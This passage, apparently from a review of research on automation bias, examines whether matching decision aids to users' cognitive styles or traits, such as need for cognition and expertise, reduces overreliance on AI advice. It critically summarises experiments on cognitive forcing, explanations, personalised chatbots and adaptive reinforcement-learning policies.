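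The finding offers some hope for matching, because a clinic could adapt its training without maintaining several versions of its software. But an interaction is not necessarily a crossover, and this one was found in initial use and may change with practice. The study also measured how managers went about their decisions. None of these experiments tested whether people accepted wrong advice, so even a clear crossover in one of them would have been only indirect evidence about automation errors.

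### Huber's objection and Robey's reply

In 1983, the management researcher George Huber argued that designers should stop waiting for research on cognitive style to produce usable rules. His article, *Cognitive Style as a Basis for MIS and DSS Designs: Much Ado About Nothing?*, concluded that the existing studies were not good enough to support practical design guidelines and that further studies were unlikely to be good enough either.

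Taylor and Benbasat (1980) had already made much of the case for the first conclusion in *A Critique of Cognitive Styles Theory and Research*. They identified poorly developed theory, many inadequately validated tests, and faulty research designs. But they accepted that styles influenced how people processed information, and they suggested ways to improve the research. Huber's second conclusion was more pessimistic because it implied that better studies would still not give designers what they needed.

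Michel and Riedel report one of his arguments from a 1981 draft of the article, that differences between users can affect one another. An analytic novice might need a different display from an analytic expert, so the designer would have to know what suited each combination of traits. With just two levels per trait, three traits produce eight kinds of user, and the ten styles in the 1978 review would produce 1,024, not counting differences in experience, age or anything else.

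Huber acknowledged that many traits probably have only small effects on performance, which would greatly reduce the number a designer had to accommodate. Small effects would also limit how much designers could improve performance by matching displays to those traits.

The argument is strongest against a system meant to fit the whole person, and it does not rule out a simpler one based on a single trait. If heuristic doctors made half as many errors with a graph and analytic doctors made half as many with a table, a clinic could benefit from matching displays to that trait alone. Experiments would have to show whether any cognitive style has such an effect, and those published by 1983 gave little reason to expect it.

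Huber advised managers to be sceptical of anyone who wanted to base a system's design on written tests of its users' cognitive styles. He also asked researchers interested in design whether more work on style was a wise use of their resources.

Goddard wrongly cites Huber in support of designing for cognitive style, a view he opposes. His abstract begins, "It is commonly believed that the user's cognitive style should be considered", but the next sentence introduces his contrary conclusions.

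Daniel Robey replied in the same issue of *Management Science* with *Cognitive Style and DSS Design*. He agreed that research on cognitive style had not produced a satisfactory basis for design guidelines and would not do so, but he thought that awareness of style could still be valuable during system development.

This more modest role does not depend on a crossover. For example, a programmer who likes detailed tables might assume that every doctor does too. Knowing that people approach problems differently could prompt the programmer to try the software with several doctors before settling on a design. Because their officers varied so much, Michel and Riedel similarly advise designers to consult multiple users instead of building an aid around one expert. Either approach could produce a single design that works for more people, without anyone having to take a style test.

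### Later critics and attempts at revival

Some researchers responded to Huber by looking for a better basis for design than cognitive style. Ramaprasad (1987), in *Cognitive Process as a Basis for MIS and DSS Design*, proposed studying the mental steps by which managers notice, define and solve problems. A doctor may work methodically through the interactions of an unfamiliar drug but rely on experience for one prescribed every day. These two processes might call for different displays, even though the doctor's cognitive style is the same.

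In *On human cognition and the design of information systems* (1997), Spence and Tsai gave 101 people four tasks and assessed both each person's cognitive style and the processes that person used on each task. They concluded that explaining performance by style was a fallacy and that process might explain it better. This agrees with a theory by Sage, described by Michel and Riedel, that people reason by analogy in familiar situations and analyse unfamiliar ones more formally. If Sage is right, a designer should pay more attention to how well a doctor knows the problem than to the doctor's general style.

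Bostrom and colleagues argued that software trainers must match their methods to differences between learners. Ruble and Stout (1993), in *Learning Styles and End-User Training*, urged readers to discount the group's results, objecting to how the group had measured learning style.

Even so, cognitive style remained popular in business research. Armstrong and Cools (2009), in *Cognitive Styles in Business and Management*, found 203 relevant articles from the previous two decades. They note that applied work had grown rapidly just as cognitive scientists were losing interest. Newer questionnaires included the Cognitive Style Index, which places people on a scale from analysis to intuition and had featured in nearly 300 studies.

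Researchers have disagreed about whether analysis and intuition belong on one scale. The Rational-Experiential Inventory, a questionnaire, treats them as separate systems that work in parallel. On that view, a doctor could be both highly analytic and highly intuitive, so a designer with one display for each style would not know which to provide.

The growth in cognitive style research also did not bring more tests of matching. Cools, Armstrong and Sadler-Smith (2010), in *Research methodology in the cognitive style field*, examined 175 studies published between 1988 and 2007. Most collected their data at one point in time and from one source, and the field relied heavily on questionnaires and students. A survey of that kind can show that intuitive people say they like graphs, but showing that they make fewer mistakes with graphs would require randomly assigning them a graph or a table.

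Huang, Yen and Hung (2012), in *Research issues of internet-integrated cognitive style*, agree that interest in style and decision aids faded because the research produced few usable results, as Huber had predicted. But they think the internet makes the subject worth reviving. People now make decisions in a more uniform technical setting, which researchers can define more easily. More people would also benefit from any improvement, and computers record what users do. With these records, researchers could stop relying on one or two sessions, but they would still have to assign displays at random to find out which ones helped.

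In *Cognitive Style as Environmentally Sensitive Individual Differences in Cognition*, the psychologists Kozhevnikov, Evans and Kosslyn also want to revive research on style, but they regard matching learning or work settings to people's styles as outdated. They propose a new classification that sorts styles by the level of thinking involved, from perception up to the control of one's own thinking, and by four broad contrasts, such as rule-based versus intuitive processing. Since different tasks call for different kinds of thinking, they suggest helping people learn to switch between them.

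Educators had searched for similar matches on a larger scale. Many teachers believe that "visual learners" learn best from pictures and "verbal learners" from words. In 2008, Harold Pashler and three other psychologists reviewed the evidence and required the same kind of proof that a matched display would need: random assignment to teaching methods within each type of learner, the same final test for everyone, and a crossover in the results. Very few studies had used a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the belief. Students did have preferences about how to learn, but that did not show that they learned more when teachers followed those preferences.

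Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no adequate reason to spend money on matching, though they did not claim to have proved that it could never work. Huber had similarly advised managers to be sceptical of style tests.

A commentary from the same year, *Incorporating Individual Differences Into the Science of Learning* (2008), discusses evidence that Sternberg, Grigorenko and Zhang had offered for adapting teaching to different learners. In that research, people learned better from teaching that took account of several styles than from teaching aimed mainly at one. This does not show whether matching each student would have worked better still, but it suggests that variety can help without anyone having to identify a student's style. The prescribing software could similarly show every doctor both the table and the graph of a patient's kidney results. A clinic would have to test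 that too, because a fuller screen gives a busy doctor more to read.

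## Experiments that match AI help to a user's traits

The display experiments of the 1970s and 1980s tested how well people used information, not whether they caught an aid's mistakes. Several recent experiments with AI come closer to testing whether fitting an aid to its user reduces automation bias. Researchers measure a trait, usually need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), and compare versions of an aid. In some experiments, they also make the advice wrong on purpose.

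### Three ways to make people think first

Much of this work builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom study the explanations that come with AI advice, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. If so, better explanations will not help until something makes people read them, and cognitive forcing might do that.

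The 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten, so someone guessing would identify the main carbohydrate source 10% of the time and get both right 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI, which correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate. Following this wrong advice therefore led to two errors, as it would for a doctor who relied on a system that gave no warning about a dangerous drug and a false warning about a safe one.

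Some people worked without AI. Others saw a plain version, which showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident the AI was. The remaining versions used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button to see it.
- **Update:** the person made both choices alone, then saw the suggestion and could change them.
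- **Wait:** a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Only the update design required people to answer before seeing the advice. With the on-demand design they could click for the advice at once, and with the wait design they could spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else. The three designs still did not differ significantly in their effects. The results below combine them, as the researchers did in their main analysis.

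| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong: followed its choice of source | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: found the main source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: found the main source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still found the main source only about half as often as people without AI.

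Forcing also left accuracy over all the meals almost unchanged. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people found the main source in about 67% of meals with forcing and 72% with plain explanations. The gap could be chance, but it is consistent with forcing making people more resistant to both right and wrong advice.

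Buçinca and colleagues also found that people liked and trusted the aid more where they did worse when its advice was wrong. The evidence was mainly correlations between people's ratings and their performance. Average ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.91 with plain explanations and 3.72 with forcing designs, and willingness to make frequent use of the system averaged 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

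People gave these ratings after using each design, so following the AI may have raised their trust in it, as may have happened in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Whatever the cause, a clinic that chose software by asking its doctors which version they preferred could end up with the one that lets more mistakes through.

### Who gained from cognitive forcing

The paper's best-known claim about individual differences is that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more. Participants answered four questions about the trait, and the researchers divided them at the median. These are the results for the meals on which the AI was wrong:

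| | High need for cognition, plain → forcing | Low need for cognition, plain → forcing | Extra benefit for the high group (rough 95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the main source | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% | 4 points (−11 to 19) |
| Both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% | 6 points (−2 to 14) |
| Followed the AI's choice of source | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% | 7 points (−14 to 28) |

All three changes were significant in the high group, but only the first was significant in the low group. Buçinca and colleagues tested each group separately and report no interaction test, which would have compared the two groups' gains directly.

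An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the effect differs between them. Suppose forcing cuts errors by 10 percentage points in both groups, but the low group's answers vary more. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, might be 4 points in the high group and 6 in the low group. An effect has to be about twice its standard error to be significant, so this one is significant in the high group (10 ÷ 4 = 2.5) but not in the low group (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7). The difference between the two effects is zero, with a standard error of about 7 points (√(4² + 6²)).

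The last column of the table applies this reasoning to the published averages and test statistics. All three intervals include zero. The high group may well have gained more, but the data are also compatible with equal gains or a somewhat larger gain in the low group.

Overreliance fell by more in the high group partly because it started higher. The relative reduction was about 26% in both groups, from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the other.

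With plain explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the wrong advice more often than those who enjoy it less, but the two groups were about equally bad at finding the main source (8% and 9%). The second group more often chose a wrong ingredient that the AI hadn't suggested (38% of the time, against 16%). They didn't follow the AI in these cases, but they didn't catch its mistake either. The overreliance rate can therefore make careless or less skilled users look sceptical, particularly when a task offers many wrong answers.

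When the AI was wrong, both groups found the main source significantly more often with forcing. Neither group's accuracy over all the meals changed significantly, and there was no crossover between the groups. A designer who wanted to reduce overreliance would have given everyone a forcing design, without needing the questionnaire.

The groups rated forcing differently. Among people high in need for cognition, average trust was 3.89 with plain explanations and 3.56 with forcing, and willingness to use the system fell by a similar amount. Ratings from people low in need for cognition did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this group might accept stricter forcing and benefit more from it. That would be a reason to match forcing to the user, but they did not test stricter designs.

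### Explanations for loan decisions

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) varied the kind of explanation and used no forcing. They asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject loan applications described by eleven facts, such as the applicant's income and credit history. They counted a decision as an error if it did not match the application's recorded outcome.

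This experiment used a real machine-learning model, unlike the meal experiment. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy in testing, and four saw all of this plus an explanation. A feature-based explanation was a bar chart of how much each fact counted for or against the applicant. A counterfactual explanation listed three altered versions of the application, such as one with a higher income, that would have changed the AI's answer. Of the other two kinds, one showed similar past applications and the other showed an if-then rule.

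After eight practice cases with feedback, people decided eight more without feedback. The screen listed the AI's accuracy as 83%, but the researchers had chosen the second set of cases so that the AI was right on only five. People agreed with its three wrong recommendations 72%, 73% and 85% of the time, though some would have made the same mistakes without the AI.

Cau and Spano expected people high in need for cognition to get more out of the explanations and so decide more accurately, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.78). The odds ratio was about 1.03, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.25. Since people were right about half the time, this interval makes a gap of more than six percentage points between the groups unlikely. The two groups also did not differ in how difficult they found the task.

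People high and low in need for cognition both ranked the facts of the application as most important to their decision, then the explanation, then the AI's recommendation and the figures that came with it. The researchers had also predicted that people low in need for cognition would rely on the AI's answer and consider the explanation last.

These results count against using need for cognition to predict who will make mistakes, but the best type of explanation could still depend on the trait. Suppose people high in need for cognition were right 60% of the time with feature-based explanations and 40% with counterfactual ones, and people low in it showed the reverse. Both groups would average 50%, even though matching explanations to the trait would raise each group's accuracy to 60%. Cau and Spano report no test for such a pattern. Their accuracy figures for the two groups also combine right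 and wrong advice, so a group that rejected both kinds of advice more often could still have average accuracy.

The differences between explanations were small as well. Neither feature-based nor counterfactual explanations improved accuracy significantly under the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01. Counterfactual ones came closest (p = 0.015), although people found them harder to understand than feature-based ones. The AI's stated confidence mattered far more. High confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the recommendation by about 3.4. A designer could do more by making those confidence figures accurate than by choosing an explanation for each user.

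Cau and Spano offer two possible reasons why they did not find the differences that earlier studies reported. The loan task may have been so demanding that a high need for cognition gave no advantage, or the trait may not reliably predict how people make decisions with AI. Their review of other work gives some support to the second reason. In the recent studies it describes, on job applications, exercise recommendations and identifying the period of a painting, need for cognition did not consistently predict outcomes such as accuracy, learning or reliance. Some of these studies used forcing or let people ask for explanations, so a lack of forcing does not seem to explain why the loan study did not find these differences.

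One earlier result in that review did look like a crossover. In a 2019 study of music recommendations, explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident in the playlists they created, and people high in it less confident. A follow-up by the same group did not find this effect, possibly because it always showed the explanations, whereas people in the original study had to open them. Confidence in a playlist is also very different from the ability to catch an aid's errors.

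### Doctors, students and broken arms

Expertise is an obvious basis for matching, though it is not a lasting trait. In *Can Less Be More?*, presented in March 2025, de Vries, Franke and Schrills compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students as they diagnosed forearm fractures in children and chose treatments.

Every participant used two aids. One recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and explained why. The other gave feedback on whatever possibilities the user wanted to test, without making a single recommendation of its own. Hospital specialists scripted both aids' output, and in 3 of the 12 cases they made the aid miscalculate how far the bone had shifted, which led to an inappropriate treatment.

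This study's design is close to right for testing a crossover, with two aids, two kinds of user and deliberately wrong advice, but the sample was far too small. With 21 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if that difference was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

On the wrong cases, the difference between the two aids did not vary significantly between physicians and students (p = 0.21), although the two groups' averages point in opposite directions, as they would in a crossover. De Vries and colleagues take this to mean that students did worse when the aid made no recommendation. But a note to their results table gives the opposite interpretation of the same numbers, so the direction of this weak pattern is unclear.

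### Tutoring students who ignore explanations

The longest attempt to go from a trait to a matched design comes from education. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for problems in which every choice has to satisfy a set of rules. The program tracks how students work and gives a hint when it predicts that they are learning poorly, such as advice to use the reset button less. The researchers added optional pages explaining why the program had chosen each hint.

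The researchers recruited 72 students and measured 11 traits and abilities, including the Big Five personality traits and reading proficiency. Of these students, 47 received at least one hint, 30 with explanations available and 17 in a control group without them. Six of the 30 never opened an explanation, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis of learning. This made the comparison less fair, because the control group still included students who would have ignored explanations if offered them.

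Learning was the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved between tests before and after the session. It averaged 49% with explanations and 45% without, but the difference was not significant. The effect of explanations did depend on conscientiousness (p = 0.035). Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, while more conscientious students tended to learn more without them.

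This is the clearest crossover pattern in any of these experiments, but it is weak evidence. Conati and colleagues tested the 11 traits separately and did not correct this result for the number of tests. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The researchers also did not test whether explanations made a significant difference within either group, so it is uncertain whether they harmed conscientious students.

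Need for cognition did not significantly change how much students learned from the explanations, but students who scored higher on it spent longer looking at them (p = 0.008). The researchers measured looking time with eye tracking rather than self-report.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, combined the findings that students low in conscientiousness seemed to benefit from explanations and that students low in need for cognition tended to neglect them. Students low in both might therefore learn more if the program pushed explanations at them.

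In the new version, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If a student closed the explanations within 27 seconds, a box appeared with a description of the explanations' value and a prompt to confirm leaving. The designers set this limit at the median time that students high in need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

The trial compared 20 students who used this version with 16 who used the original, all of them below the earlier group's median on both traits. Students using the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for those using the original. The automatic opening probably caused most of the increase, because 7 of the 10 students who saw the warning box dismissed it.

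Learning gains averaged 0.7 with the new version and 0.2 with the original, where 1 is the largest possible improvement. This difference is nearly three standard deviations, far more than a change to a teaching program usually achieves, but the trial was small and a larger one would probably find a smaller effect. Students who looked at explanations for longer tended to learn more, but the two students in the original group who spent the most time on the later pages learned very little.

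The trial cannot show that matching helped, because every student had the same combination of traits. Conscientious students might have learned just as much if the explanation had opened automatically, in which case the program should open it for everyone. To test this, Bahel and colleagues would have needed a second pair of groups, made up of students high in both traits.

Both tutoring studies measured learning, not automation errors. The researchers did not plant wrong hints, so nobody knows whether students who read the explanations would have been better or worse at spotting one. In the study by Conati and colleagues, students with explanations trusted the program more to give appropriate hints, but that trust is useful only when the hints are appropriate. A doctor who reads the reasons behind each drug warning might likewise learn more pharmacology and still accept a false warning more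 readily.

### Personalising an AI adviser

Language models make matching much easier, since a designer can adapt an adviser to each user with a paragraph of instructions. Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested two ways of doing so in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026). In the study, 240 Americans who had invested in shares ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and ranked them again.

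Style-based personalisation adapted the chatbot's manner to the person's Big Five scores. A very extraverted person, for instance, got an energetic adviser that used exclamation marks and emojis. Context-based personalisation tied the chatbot's arguments to the person's values and details of their life, such as their job, age, income and household. A quarter of the participants had both, a quarter had neither and the rest had one or the other. The chatbot used the same facts and sequence of arguments in every condition.

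| | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their ranking: context-based personalisation | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Changed their ranking: style-based personalisation | 40.8% | 53.3% |

Context-based personalisation made people reconsider (p < 0.001) and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking. The effect of style-based personalisation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.35). The comparison was somewhat uneven, because people noticed the personal context much more than the matched style. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how far the advice drew on people's own situation rose by 2.2 points with context-based personalisation, while ratings of how well the chatbot's manner suited them rose by only half a point with style-based personalisation.

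The study did not measure errors. Rahman and colleagues chose companies that were about equally attractive, so no ranking was correct. They rotated the chatbot's recommendation through all six possible rankings, and the chatbot presented each one as its own judgement. People with context-based personalisation therefore moved further towards a recommendation that was not based on the companies' merits. In terms of the simple model of errors, the personal context made the advice more convincing without making it easier to check. People might not accept a plainly bad investment as readily, since here they had no strong reason to reject the recommendation.

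Context-based personalisation did not detectably change how correct, intelligent or trustworthy people thought the chatbot was. They did report being more influenced, so they were at least partly aware of the effect, but this awareness did not prevent it.

The experiment also does not show whether the match itself mattered, because it only compared advisers that suited their users with a flat, impersonal one. A lively manner might appeal to introverts too, and any concrete story about a household budget might persuade people more than no story. To separate the effect of fit from these other effects, researchers would have to give some participants an adviser matched to somebody else.

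The study compared users only by their self-reported expertise. Among beginner and intermediate investors, 52% changed their ranking, compared with 39% of advanced and expert investors. That difference was not significant after correction, though the less experienced group reported feeling significantly more influenced. The study found no reliable evidence that either form of personalisation affected the two groups differently.

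### The studies side by side

The table lists the trait or other characteristic that each study measured and whether a crossover appeared.

| Study | Participants | What varied | User characteristic | What counted as an error | Crossover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 199 online workers | No AI, plain explanations or cognitive forcing | Need for cognition | Following the AI's wrong choice, or missing the main carbohydrate source | No. Forcing helped both groups on wrong advice, and the paper reports no interaction test |
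| Cau and Spano | 288 online participants | No AI, AI alone or AI with one of four kinds of explanation | Need for cognition | A loan decision that did not match the recorded outcome | No test reported. The two groups were equally accurate |
| de Vries and colleagues | 11 physicians and 10 medical students | A recommendation or feedback on the user's own ideas | Expertise | A wrong decision about a fracture, including cases with wrong advice | Not significant, and the direction is unclear |
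| Conati and colleagues | 41 students in the learning analysis | Hints with or without explanations | 11 traits and abilities | None. The study measured learning | A pattern for conscientiousness, one of 11 characteristics tried |
| Bahel and colleagues | 36 students | Explanations that opened automatically or on request | Low need for cognition and low conscientiousness | None. The study measured learning | Impossible to test, because all the students had the same traits |
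| Rahman and colleagues | 240 investors | Style-based and context-based personalisation | Big Five, personal circumstances and values, expertise | None. No ranking was correct | No test of mismatched advisers, and no reliable difference by expertise |

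## Adapting help to how a person uses it

An aid can record how people use its advice and adjust its help accordingly, instead of relying on their descriptions of themselves. If a doctor keeps accepting the prescribing software's mistakes, the software could start prompting the doctor for a judgement before it shows a warning. A colleague who usually catches the mistakes could keep seeing warnings immediately. This can reduce errors only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour and a different form of help works better for people who over-rely on the aid.

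### Whether overreliance persists

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, examined both conditions in two online experiments with logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the participant played a doctor who had to choose one medicine for an alien, using a list of its symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Besides the best medicine, a second one also worked but treated fewer of the symptoms.

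A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was not the best one. Some participants had no AI, some saw its advice along with the puzzle, and some saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change (a form of cognitive forcing). The rest got a random mixture of the three.

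In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without countdown timers. People who had worked against the clock kept up much the same pace after the timers disappeared, which blurred the comparison. In the second experiment, 316 people therefore worked a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them. These are the second experiment's results:

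| | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice with the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after own answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |
| Random mixture | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 |

Time pressure increased overreliance among people who saw the advice with the puzzle (p = 0.008). Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the three kinds of help, with or without timers.

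To test whether overreliance persists, Swaroop and colleagues divided people into a more reliant half, the "overreliers", and a less reliant half. A person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, both without time pressure (χ² = 19.6, N = 130) and with it (χ² = 16.1, N = 136). The χ² statistic measures how far a result departs from chance. For two equal groups, these values mean that roughly 68% of people stayed in the same group over the 20 minutes, compared with 50% by chance.

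The persistence may not come from a personal trait. Someone who finds the rules hard to follow will miss the AI's mistakes in both halves of the session. People also had the same kind of help throughout. If that help encouraged overreliance, it could make them look more consistent than they would be elsewhere.

The first experiment also suggests that the setting matters. Behaviour in an opening shift with timers predicted who would over-rely in the other three shifts (p = 0.006), but behaviour in an opening shift without timers did not (p = 0.64). The second result comes from only 41 people, so it is weak evidence of a difference. Still, software fitted to a doctor's habits on a quiet morning might predict the same doctor's behaviour poorly in a crowded clinic.

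Personality predicted overreliance only marginally. The researchers asked 12 questions about the Big Five traits, four about need for cognition and two about performance under time pressure, and found no significant relationship. But the printed correlations and p-values do not agree. The paper reports a correlation of −0.31 between need for cognition and overreliance with a p-value of 0.10, but for a sample of the stated size the p-value should be about 0.0002. It also reports a correlation of −0.04 between overreliance and response time with a p-value of 0.0008, which should be about 0.6. The paper may have printed regression coefficients instead of correlations. Whatever the reason, the figures are poor evidence for or against a link with personality.

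Swaroop and colleagues then explored whether the two groups needed different help, among the people who had received the random mixture under time pressure. On hard puzzles, overreliers scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others scored about the same either way, so waiting for the advice only slowed them down. On easy puzzles, overreliers did equally well either way but were faster when the advice came with the puzzle.

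This suggests asking for the user's own answer first only when an overrelier faces a hard case. But the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not test this approach on new people. Judging by the sample size and the time per puzzle, the 55% and 70% come from about 23 overreliers who each solved around four hard puzzles with each kind of help.

### How an adaptive system chooses

A designer could write such rules by hand or have a computer derive them from records of how people responded to different kinds of help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions lead to the highest reward. "Offline" means that it learns from records collected earlier rather than from the people it is currently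 helping.

Participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, given that person's health, goals and preferences. The system worked as follows:

1. Before each decision, it took in five facts. These were whether the user's need for cognition was high or low, which of four topics the question turned on (such as safety), whether the AI's advice was right, how well the user had done on that topic so far, and how well the user had done on three opening questions. With two levels for everything except the topic, there were 64 possible situations.
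2. It chose one of four forms of help: nothing, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.
3. It received a reward. One version got a point when the user answered correctly. Another got a point when the user later answered a question on the same topic correctly without help, which rewarded learning.
4. It updated a score for that form of help in that situation.

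The score, *Q*, changes by this rule:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* + *γ* max *Q*′ − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward, *α* sets how far one result moves the score, max *Q*′ is the highest score available in the next situation, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. For the version that rewarded accuracy, the researchers set *γ* to zero, so each score moved towards the latest result. With *α* at 0.1, a score of 0.60 would rise to 0.64 after a correct answer and fall to 0.54 after a wrong one.

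The records came from 142 people who had received the forms of help more or less at random. They made 3,408 decisions, an average of about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of situation and help. The system then used whichever form of help had the highest score in each situation. During the later trials, the help a user received could change as their record on a topic improved, but the scores stayed fixed.

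In trials with 316 and 964 people, the version that rewarded accuracy led to significantly more correct answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. This held for people high and low in need for cognition. In the larger trial, it also led to more correct answers than showing only explanations or choosing the help at random. People low in need for cognition reached 77% accuracy with it, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

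The researchers told the system whether the AI was right, which no clinic could do. The system learned to show right advice and mostly to withhold wrong advice. A clinic that knew which advice was wrong would just correct it. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. A real system would have to use an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, so it would sometimes hide right advice or show wrong advice.

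Need for cognition did not significantly change which help the accuracy version chose (p = 0.10). However, when the AI was wrong, the system often offered people low in the trait the button instead of nothing. They pressed it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in the trait, so for them it was almost the same as no advice.

The version that rewarded learning did choose differently for the two groups (p = 0.002). In the smaller trial, people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but this result did not replicate in the larger trial. The two goals can also conflict. In the larger trial, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also over-relied more. Designers therefore have to choose the reward carefully, because software rewarded whenever a doctor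 accepted a warning would learn to be persuasive.

### Adapting to the case or to the person

Much of the benefit in these trials came from adapting to the case, since the system withheld advice that was wrong for everyone. Adapting to the person means giving two people different help with the same case because of what each has done before. An experiment that combines both kinds of adaptation can make personalisation look more useful than it is.

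The system in Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) adapted its help mainly to the case. The study asked 1,096 participants to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. In the adaptive condition, each participant made an estimate, and the system then decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate. It had learned to predict when the algorithm's estimate was likely to be closer to the truth than the participant's, using 6,250 predictions by 250 other people. It considered the defendant, the algorithm's estimate and the participant's first estimate, but nothing about the participant's history, so two participants who gave the same estimate for the same defendant would get the same help.

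The score below is one minus the squared error, so higher is better:

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the system predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

The system showed the estimate in 37% of cases and made the right choice about showing it in 74%. The average score was higher than under constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin, but the mix of errors also changed. If a risk estimate above 30% counts as a warning, people with the adaptive system missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. They wrongly flagged 23% of the others, compared with 38%. With prescribing software, a similar change would mean that prescribers heeded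 fewer unnecessary warnings but prescribed dangerous drugs more often.

The best form of help can also depend on the aid's overall accuracy, which a designer could take into account without knowing anything about the user. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted news items into three categories with help from an AI. When the AI was 90% accurate, people did best with a plain recommendation. When it was 65% accurate, they made fewer errors on the items it got wrong if it gave evidence for and against each category instead of recommending one.

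Designers who pick out the AI's uncertain cases still have to decide what to show people in them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the AI's top two answers on items where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right (p = 0.006). The 5.3-point rise when the AI was wrong was not statistically significant.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, adapted the help to the person as well as the case. Their 293 participants used five facts about someone, such as age and occupation, to judge whether he or she earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. A program then used these answers to work out if-then rules that the participant seemed to be using, and the participant could correct them.

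For each new case, the program found ten similar cases with known outcomes and applied the person's rules to them. It gave each one a weight of 2/(2 + *d*), where *d* measures how different it was from the new case, and counted the remaining weight as a 50% chance of being right. For example, if all ten cases had a weight of 0.5 and the person's rules got eight right, the estimated chance that the person would be right on the new case would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%. If the AI's confidence was lower than the estimated chance, the program treated the person as the better judge.

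One version of the aid displayed both estimates. A second asked for the person's answer first when the person seemed the better judge, and a third showed an explanation but no recommendation in those cases. People using the three versions were 75% to 77% accurate, compared with 72% for people who always saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Only the version that asked for an answer first improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.027). People using the second and third versions also agreed with wrong recommendations significantly less often, and their agreement with right ones did not change significantly.

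That is promising evidence about overreliance, but it doesn't show that the personal estimates caused the improvement. The comparison group always saw the recommendation immediately, so asking people to answer first at arbitrary times might have worked as well. To test this, Ma, Lei and colleagues would have needed another group whose help was based on somebody else's estimates.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that starts with no information about a user. One version starts with an estimated error rate of 50% for every form of help. After each answer, it updates these estimates based on how often the user was wrong with each form of help in the most similar earlier cases. It then usually picks the form with the lowest error rate, but gives some preference to forms it has rarely tried. Unlike the system by Buçinca and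 colleagues, it keeps learning from the current user.

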